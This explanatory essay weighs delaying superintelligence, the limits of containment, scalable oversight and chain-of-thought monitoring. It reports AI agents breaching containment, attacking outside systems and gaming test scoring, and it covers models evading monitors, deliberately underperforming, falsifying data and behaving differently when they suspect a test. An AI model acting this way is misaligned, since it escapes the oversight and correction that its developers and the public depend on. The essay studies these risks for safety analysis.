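In the same interview, Suleyman dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame". Any such figure is partly guesswork. But someone who wants to delay superintelligence must believe that the reduction in risk outweighs the lost time, and rough estimates of both make that belief easier to examine.

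Suppose people will build superintelligence either now or after a delay. If it goes well, it is worth 1. If it ends in catastrophe, it is worth 0. Each year of delay loses a fixed share of the value, because some people die whom AI could have saved, or because another disaster happens first. Delay is then worthwhile if

(1 − later risk) × (1 − yearly loss)^years > 1 − present risk

In a hypothetical case, launching now carries a 10% risk of failure, and each year of delay loses 0.5% of the value of success. Launching now is therefore worth 0.9 of that value. A five-year delay keeps 0.995^5, or about 97.5%, of the value, so waiting is better only if the later chance of success is above 0.9 ÷ 0.975, or 92.3%. The delay must therefore reduce the risk from 10% to below about 7.7%, which means removing a little under a quarter of it.

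The break-even risk changes quickly with the length of the delay and the yearly loss:

| Length of delay | 0.1% lost each year | 0.5% lost each year | 1% lost each year | 2% lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.9% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 years | 9.5% | 7.7% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 9.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% | never worth it |
| 20 years | 8.2% | 0.5% | never worth it | never worth it |

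If each year of delay loses 0.5% of the value, even a delay that made superintelligence perfectly safe would stop being worthwhile after about 21 years. If the present risk were only 1%, a five-year delay could never be worthwhile, because it would lose 2.5% of the value to remove a 1% risk.

Delay could postpone very large benefits. Suleyman expects medical superintelligence within a few years and cheap, abundant renewable energy before 2040, with AI playing a big part. He also cites Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's hope that global economic growth could rise to 10% a year. Five years at 10% would leave the economy 39% larger than five years at 3%. People who are more confident about such benefits should assume a higher yearly loss from delay.

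Humanist superintelligence would reduce that loss if it worked as Suleyman hopes. If narrow and restricted systems could deliver 80% of the benefits during the delay, a yearly loss of 0.5% would fall to 0.1%, and the later risk would only have to be below 9.5% instead of 7.7%. Suleyman's alternative therefore strengthens his case for limits, provided the narrow systems don't depend on the same general models that people are trying to hold back.

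A delay that people can end early is better than a fixed one. Suppose the 10% estimate reflects a real risk that is equally likely to be zero or 20%, and a year of research would reveal which. People then launch if the risk is zero, or wait five more years to cut it to 10% if it is 20%. With a yearly loss of 0.5%, this plan is worth 0.934, while waiting six years whatever the research shows is worth 0.922 and launching immediately is worth 0.9. The advantage depends on research giving a reliable answer and on people acting on it.

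### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has gained, so it has to choose how long to continue.

Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, the expected loss is 1% × v. Society should stop when the gain and the loss are equal:

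v = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Jones starts with v at 6, roughly its value in the United States. As people get richer, v rises because each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while they would lose more by dying. How long people should continue depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

Suppose using AI carries a 1% yearly risk that everyone dies. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow about 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, with each doubling of consumption quartering the value of an extra dollar, as is commonly assumed, society should stop after about four and a half years. It would be 57% richer and would have run a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly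 risk is 2%, society should use AI only while v is no higher than 5. Since v is already 6, society shouldn't start.

Jones also considers AI that extends life, for which people could reasonably accept far more risk. A tenth car adds very little to someone's life, but ten more healthy years may be nearly as good as the ten before them. Someone who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50% risk of death for a treatment that doubled the time they had left.

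In the simple model, the yearly risk is the same whenever people use AI, so waiting doesn't make AI safer. The model can therefore help us decide how much danger growth can justify, but not whether five years of safety research would be worthwhile. It also assumes that society can stop, keep the technology's benefits, and face no further danger, which a superintelligence might not allow.

### Whose welfare counts

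In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without great advances in medicine, so avoiding the operation isn't safe either. He deliberately counts only people who already exist.

In his simplest comparison, the average person has about 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it raises expected lifespan if

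(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years, the limit would be 50%, and if it added ten years, 20%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Someone who would accept a 90% risk rather than never build it could still prefer to wait a year if that would reduce the risk to 80%.

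When the choice is between now and later, the yearly loss from delay depends on whose lives count. About 62 million people die each year, about 0.76% of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. The table applies the break-even formula to a five-year delay with a present risk of 10%, using round figures for the chance of dying at ages 20 and 80.

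| Whose welfare counts | Yearly loss | Later risk must be below |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Everyone alive today | 0.76% | 6.5% |
| An 80-year-old | 5% | never worth it |
| All future generations | about one in a billion | just under 10% |

The last row uses Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argues that if all possible future lives count equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. That is a reduction of about one billionth per year of delay. On this view, almost any delay that makes catastrophe less likely is worth it. Bostrom's work therefore supports both haste and great patience, depending on which group of people he is considering.

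A younger person and an older person could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a five-year delay. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off also favours speed, since people who are sick or near death have the least time to wait. But whether an 80-year-old gains from speed depends on AI producing cures quickly and on the patient being able to get them. Trials, factories and hospitals would all take time. If superintelligence took ten years to affect most deaths, a delay would still postpone the cures, but few 80-year-olds would live to benefit even without the delay.

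Suleyman doesn't count the interests of AI systems, because he sees no evidence that they are conscious. If some future systems did have welfare, keeping them contained might harm them, and the calculation would have to include that harm.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Every case for delay depends on the risk falling in the meantime, and time alone won't reduce it. In the original example, the risk has to fall by about 5% of its current value each year for a five-year delay to break even. If a delay would either cut the risk from 10% to 3% or leave it unchanged, the chance of the cut would have to be at least one in three.

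The speed of safety research also determines how long to wait. Starting from a 10% risk and a yearly loss of 0.5%, the best delay is the one that ends when another year of research would remove less danger than the year would cost:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 10% |
| 5% | 2 years | 9.0% |
| 10% | 7 years | 4.8% |
| 50% | 4 years | 0.6% |

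The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting isn't worth it, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough. Someone who opposes a long pause may therefore be either hopeful or despairing about safety research.

Delay could even increase the risk. A less careful developer might overtake the one that stopped. Chips would also probably keep getting cheaper. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a dollar would buy about 7.6 times as much computing after five years, so the first model trained after the pause could be a much larger jump than the postponed one. If the risk rose from 10% to 12%, the five-year delay would reduce the value from 0.9 to about 0.86. A limit on computing power that outlasted the pause could prevent such a jump, but somebody would have to enforce it.

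The timing of a pause also matters, because researchers may learn little about a superintelligence by studying much weaker systems, and could make faster progress once they have something close to one. Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment under many of the assumptions he tries. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

This plan also depends on containment, so it is closer to Suleyman's than it sounds. During the pause, a developer would have to stop a very capable, nearly finished system from escaping, and stop anyone from stealing it or releasing it early. If capability rises continuously, the developer would also have to recognise when to pause, and pausing one model generation too late might leave it with a system it couldn't contain. Bostrom's plan would let people develop AI faster than Suleyman wants, but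 containment would have to work on a more dangerous system.

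## What containment can and cannot do

Suleyman's and Bostrom's plans both depend on containment that works. Developers can limit what a system can reach, what it may do, how capable it is, who can obtain it, and how long it runs before people can stop it. Each limit protects against different dangers and makes the system somewhat less useful.

### Five kinds of limit

| Limit on | Protects against | Usefulness lost |
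|---|---|---|
| access to the world | direct damage to outside computers and equipment | live information and quick results |
| permitted actions | harmful steps that a person or a fixed rule can recognise | speed, because someone has to approve the work |
| capability or generality | abilities that the system doesn't have | any work that needs those abilities |
| who can obtain the system | misuse, and outsiders removing the safeguards | benefits to everyone without access |
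| uninterrupted running | harm that would continue after someone notices it | reliability, for people who depend on the system |

A drug company that uses an AI system to design medicines could run it on computers with no outside connection and have staff carry data in and designs out. The system then couldn't damage a hospital's records, but it also couldn't read this morning's trial results or order a laboratory test.

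If the company did connect the system, it could still restrict what the system does, for instance by letting it draft orders that a chemist must approve. If the system drafts 2,000 orders a day and each chemist can review 50, the company needs 40 chemists. If it has only four, they can review a random tenth of the orders, and a dangerous order has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. Review also works only if the chemists can tell what an order is for.

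The company could instead train a system that knows chemistry and little else, which Bostrom calls stunting. A system can't use an ability it lacks, so this limit still helps when somebody makes a mistake with the others. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on his chapter about control, Bostrom thought it would be hard to make a system weak enough to be safe but still useful. A strong system may also infer a lot from little information. Suleyman's domain-specific systems rely partly on this kind of limit. Aguirre would cap the computing power used to run AI, as well as to train it, so that systems couldn't operate too quickly.

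Keeping the weights private and vetting customers make it harder for criminals to misuse the system. But these controls don't prevent harm that the system causes while the company itself is using it. They also leave power concentrated in a few companies, which Aguirre counts among the main dangers of AGI.

Being able to stop a system limits how long any harm lasts. Bostrom discusses tripwires, which test a system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. In a review of Bostrom's book, Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That could work on a system in one building if people noticed the danger in time. But a system becomes harder to shut down as people come to depend on it. A hospital that had replaced its pharmacists with software, for example, couldn't easily switch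 the software off.

A member of the reading group suggested planned halts, in which the system would wait for instructions after each 1% improvement in its results. Programmers could then catch a bad direction early. But doubling the results takes 70 such improvements, so if each review took a day, a doubling would need ten weeks of reviews.

Bostrom's list also includes incentives, which reward a system for cooperating. These aren't really containment, because they work only if the system wants the reward and expects to get it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that a superintelligence might not trust people to deliver the reward.

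Developers can combine several limits. If three limits each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one such action in 1,000 gets through. But the failures may share a cause. A system that won the staff's trust might get wider access, easier approval and a postponed shutdown all at once, and the three limits together would then stop few more dangerous actions than one alone.

### Usefulness and isolation

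A system that affects nothing is safe but useless. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, where nobody could benefit from it. Any useful output gives the system some influence, because people will act differently as a result.

The philosopher David Chalmers considered building AI inside a simulated world and watching it there until people knew whether it was benign. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his conclusion that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". People have to observe the system to learn anything from it, and observing it lets information out.

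Chalmers thought information leaking in was dangerous too. A superintelligence that had read human writing could learn enough psychology to get people to release it, so he wanted designers to tell it as little about humans as possible. Developers have done the opposite with language models by training them on human writing.

He was more hopeful about early systems. He expected that people could at first study them without giving them control over anything, then relax the limits in stages. If the systems turned out to be conscious, he thought it might be wrong to switch the simulation off, but that people could still slow it down.

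An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, is a compromise between a sealed box and full access. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on using and controlling oracles, finds that even this narrow approach is difficult. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people could still fall for traps and manipulation or come to depend on the answers, but it considers oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs.

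Alfonseca and colleagues mention a stricter proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which limits the system to yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries one bit of information, so 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. That is enough to pick one molecule from a million candidates, but the plans for a factory to make it might take millions of bits. A narrow channel therefore leaves the system less able to manipulate people, but also less able to help them. Even so, if health officials ask whether a vaccine is safe for everyone and act on a false yes, that one-bit answer could lead to thousands of deaths.

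Containment could preserve much of an AI's benefit in fields where people can check its answers before acting on them, but very little where checking is hard. A chemist can test a proposed molecule on cells before anyone takes it as a medicine, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof, provided the program has no bugs. Advice on running a country's economy is much harder to check in advance.

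*Superintelligence 13* warns that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly buy time, since a less careful developer may still build an unrestricted system. It compares them to slowing down AI research, which helps only while people look for a better solution. But it adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a contained system could itself help people reach a more stable situation.

### A proof that total containment is impossible

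Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They treat the superintelligence as a program, R, which receives the state of the world, D, as its input. It is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy has two parts:

- Harm(R, D) answers yes if running R on D would harm humans, and no if it wouldn't.
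- Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm answers yes and allows it if Harm answers no.

Harm must always return a correct answer. It must also reach that answer without hurting anyone, so Alfonseca and colleagues assume it would have to simulate the program in isolation.

The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

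Even a very short program can be hard to predict. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. To know whether that code ever stops, we would have to know whether the conjecture is true.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

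1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that harms humans.
3. T can't harm anyone itself, because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. A yes means that T stops, and a no means that T runs forever.
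5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

If T were the Goldbach program, for example, Harm would have to settle the conjecture before it could say whether HaltHarm was dangerous.

These steps are about programs in general. To apply them to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program a computer can run, that its inputs could be just as varied, and that it could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

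Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to intelligence using a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It implies that no procedure can examine every possible program and decide which are superintelligent. They infer that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. That fits the idea that nothing marks a boundary on the capability curve, but it isn't strong support for it, since testers only have to assess the particular models that developers build.

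### What the proof leaves open

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes the same point about safety, that nobody needs to judge every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have also used formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a particular program, to show that an operating system does what its designers specified.

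A problem can be unsolvable in general but solvable in particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, researchers hadn't settled the case of programs with five internal states, where the best known candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state program that stops runs for longer.

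Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that engineers could design it not to, because the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues argue in their paper that verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted.

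CSER has the stronger logical argument, since a system can be extremely useful without being able to run every conceivable program. In practice, though, a train scheduler is far simpler than a network with billions of weights. CSER also accepts that a program can be predictable in principle and still have unintended consequences.

Engineers could verify the barrier around an AI without having to understand the AI. They may be able to prove that a small device lets only a yes or a no through, however complicated the system behind it is. The proof would establish one limit on the AI's output, but it wouldn't show that the answers were safe to act on.

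The definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because the strategy has to let every harmless program run. A cautious developer can drop that requirement and refuse to run any system that nobody has shown to be safe. This is consistent with the theorem, since a rule that refuses every program never lets a harmful one through. But any checker that always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones, which makes it less useful.

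A developer could also accept a small risk of error. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that an imperfect checker might have an arbitrarily low error rate, though never zero. People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. But Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from this experience about a superintelligence, whose behaviour would be harder to predict because it could adapt.

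Strictly speaking, the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. An isolated machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or start repeating itself. A checker could in principle run the machine that long to see which happens. But that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real computers have far more than 300 bits.

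So the theorem does little to settle whether people could contain a superintelligence. The practical objections are more serious. *On Controllability of AI* reports a general consensus among researchers that people couldn't keep a powerful AI confined, though in 2020 the researchers had almost no real cases to base that view on.

### Containment failures in 2026

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed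 US government websites during the summer. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and the company stopped the training run, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused further work on its most capable models.

These cases show that two leading developers couldn't reliably isolate systems well short of superintelligence. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so its failures don't show that a model can defeat a well-built barrier. But people will also set up the barriers around any superintelligence, and they will sometimes make similar mistakes.

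*Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who doubted that control would be a serious problem. As far as he could tell, AI had never made a decision its creators regretted, and if it did, they would change the algorithms. AI has clearly made such decisions since then, but his second claim has held up better, because developers were still able to stop their systems and work on the safeguards. Nobody knows whether they could do that with a superintelligence.

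We can't tell from the incidents how often containment fails, because we don't know how many similar tests ended without trouble. Several happened while developers were testing how well the models could break into computers. The incidents are also weak evidence that AI systems want to escape. METR judged that the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. But containment is supposed to work whatever a system's goals are, so these incidents still count as containment failures.

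Containment failures in weaker systems are more informative than successes, because a barrier that holds today's models might still fail against a much more capable one. The incidents provide less evidence about better-built isolation, and none about limits on capability, because nobody was relying on such limits.

Being able to stop a system helps little if nobody knows when to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident.

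## Whether safety research can keep pace with capability

As AI systems improve, it becomes harder to find out what they can do and what they are doing. Whether developers can safely go further therefore depends on how quickly safety research improves.

### What keeping pace means

Safety research keeps pace if oversight, evaluation and alignment are good enough for each level of capability before any system reaches it. Good oversight lets people, or AI systems they trust, see what a system is doing. Good evaluation lets them find out what it could do, and good alignment makes it unlikely to attempt serious harm. The standard rises with capability because people can usually repair a weak system's mistakes more easily than a strong one's.

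A company could spend as much on safety as on capability, and its safety work could still fall behind because the safety problems may be harder. The starting date matters as well as the speed. Suppose systems reach a new level every 12 months. A safety team that needs 14 months per level could stay ahead for a while if it starts early enough, while a team that needs only six could be behind at first if it starts late.

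| Level | Systems reach it | Team A is ready | Team B is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 12 | month 6 | month 30 |
| 2 | month 24 | month 20 | month 36 |
| 3 | month 36 | month 34 | month 42 |
| 4 | month 48 | month 48 | month 48 |
| 5 | month 60 | month 62 | month 54 |

Team B works twice as fast as the developers but finishes its safeguards late for the first three levels. If a level 3 system could do irreversible harm, only Team A would have safeguards ready in time.

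Developers can also help safety research keep pace by delaying development. In 2026 OpenAI kept many of its Astra training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules, and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

### Weak overseers and strong systems

Any AI systems that people use to monitor a superintelligence may be weaker than it is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, the Houdini. They use Elo ratings, which also rank chess players. Each model gets a rating G for its results as a Guard and a rating H for its results as a Houdini, and

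chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below the Houdini wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%.

These ratings depend in turn on general capability, which Engels and colleagues measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect a model below some level of capability to be hopeless at a given game. Above that level, its rating should rise in a straight line until it plays perfectly. They tested this idea on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can leave a total of 1, 6, 11 or 16 after every turn can't lose, so a model that has found this rule can't improve by becoming more intelligent.

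Whether oversight keeps pace depends on the slopes of the two lines. If Guards gain more than Houdinis from each extra point of general capability, oversight gets easier as both improve. Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above its overseer in general capability. At a 400-point gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

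| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of more general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers must find the killer among them | both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge hears two debaters and picks the correct side | judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | find a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
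| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | overseers improve, the escaping AI barely does | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate gave the judge almost no help. It seems to work far better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The trend is more encouraging on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where more capable judges chose better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, since a stronger pair argues better on both sides. On another set of questions, the judge's capability made little difference. Debate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

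Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes, but the reason is fairly harmless. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Guards found the working backdoors of stronger models no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

People could also oversee a much stronger system in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, and every step would have to succeed. Suppose that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general capability, and that each point of general capability adds one point to both game ratings. Suppose also that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general capability.

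| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each game easier but add more chances to fail, so they help only up to a point. Even the best plan in this example fails two times in three. When the game favours the Houdini, a single step works best, though it still usually fails.

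Each new generation of systems would require the whole process again. If the process failed 10% of the time, people would probably have lost control by the seventh generation. By comparison, American regulators require nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

These numbers aren't forecasts for a real superintelligence. Engels and colleagues told ordinary models to deceive, the wargame task was to write a story about escaping rather than to escape, and they simulated only single steps of oversight. Failures in a real chain might also be linked, because an overseer that misses a flaw could pass it on to its successor. The model is more useful as a guide to what developers should measure, namely whether their monitors are improving faster than the systems they watch.

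### Astra's chain of thought

Developers can monitor a reasoning model by having a second model read its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This method is a by-product of capability research. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the first results to convince him that reasoning models would scale came in mid-2023. A later capability advance could make the method unusable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Pachocki and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

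OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people can less reliably tell what it is doing and why. Astra's chains of thought are shorter, sometimes empty, and leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the difference disappears when Astra writes at length, but it has less need to do so because it can do more without visible reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can complete without such reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

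Astra can also control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one case, told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. When OpenAI first introduced this kind of test, it found that reasoning models "struggle to control their chains of thought", which it considered good news for monitoring.

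Monitors can read a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's own systems while doing an ordinary coding job. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only the chain of thought, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes rated the sabotage as not urgent enough to page the security team.

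A model's actions reveal much less when it misbehaves by doing a job badly. A model that deliberately fails a safety test looks like one that can't pass it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in this way, Astra could do so without alerting monitors built to detect such underperformance.

In these experiments OpenAI mostly instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so the results show more about its ability to evade them than its tendency to do so. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, so a harmful plan that needs long reasoning should still be visible. But OpenAI warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says this monitoring very likely won't be able to do its present job in a year.

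Astra's design caused further concern. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI is confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The experts in Fortune's report worried more that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

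### Better behaviour and weaker evidence

OpenAI released Astra partly because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the primary defence and monitoring an additional layer. The company reran 54,218 past coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

The comparison is valid only if the monitor works equally well for Sol and Astra. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, each had about 81 real cases, and Astra was no better. A gap that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI's production monitor reads actions as well as reasoning. But when monitoring gets worse, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour.

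A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the rerun tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is somewhat reassuring. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, about half of Astra's samples mentioned that the situation might be a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

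AISI's results depended heavily on the instructions. In simulated hacking exercises that didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the exercise might be a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

Some tests have become too easy to be informative. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models pass almost every case. A saturated safety test is partly good news, since the model now handles those cases. A saturated capability test is worse, because a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous needs a test that the model fails.

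### Assessments of the field

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest attempt to assess the evidence. Its second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to its press release (PR Newswire, 2026). It found that general-purpose AI had continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. Its view of risk management was much less positive, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers can't predict new capabilities, researchers understand too little about how models work, and commercial incentives discourage companies from being open.

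Nine months after the report's first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl released an interim update, saying in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. A month later, Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025) released a second update, on technical safeguards, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers, based on assessments by seven outside reviewers. The weakest category was existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks such as losing control of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got D+ in this category, Google DeepMind got D and the other six failed. Eight of the companies also had an overall grade from the previous winter; four of those grades had since fallen and only Meta's had risen. Reviewers doubted that interpretability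 (the study of a model's inner workings) and chain-of-thought monitoring would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public documents and that four companies didn't answer the institute's survey. A company could therefore do good research and still get a poor grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, though it doesn't set the grades itself. But some people in the industry are worried too. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Scientist Warns AI Could Outpace Human Control, Calls For Slowdowns* reports that Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed.

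### Automated safety research

Researchers are making rapid progress on some safety problems. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and Astra reduced the share of successful prompt injections in one set of tests from 3.8% to 0.2%. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, but the reduction is large for one generation.

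AI can also do some of the research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, chose a method, described it in a short paper and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and disqualified methods that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents shared their findings, but they couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

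A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every test. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another would have an ordinary average of 34% but a combined score of only 16%.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

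The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted a single idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was more likely to have benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine them. Cost is a strong argument for that arrangement. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips for training, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

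The agents reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In follow-up experiments on sycophancy, the full setup closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

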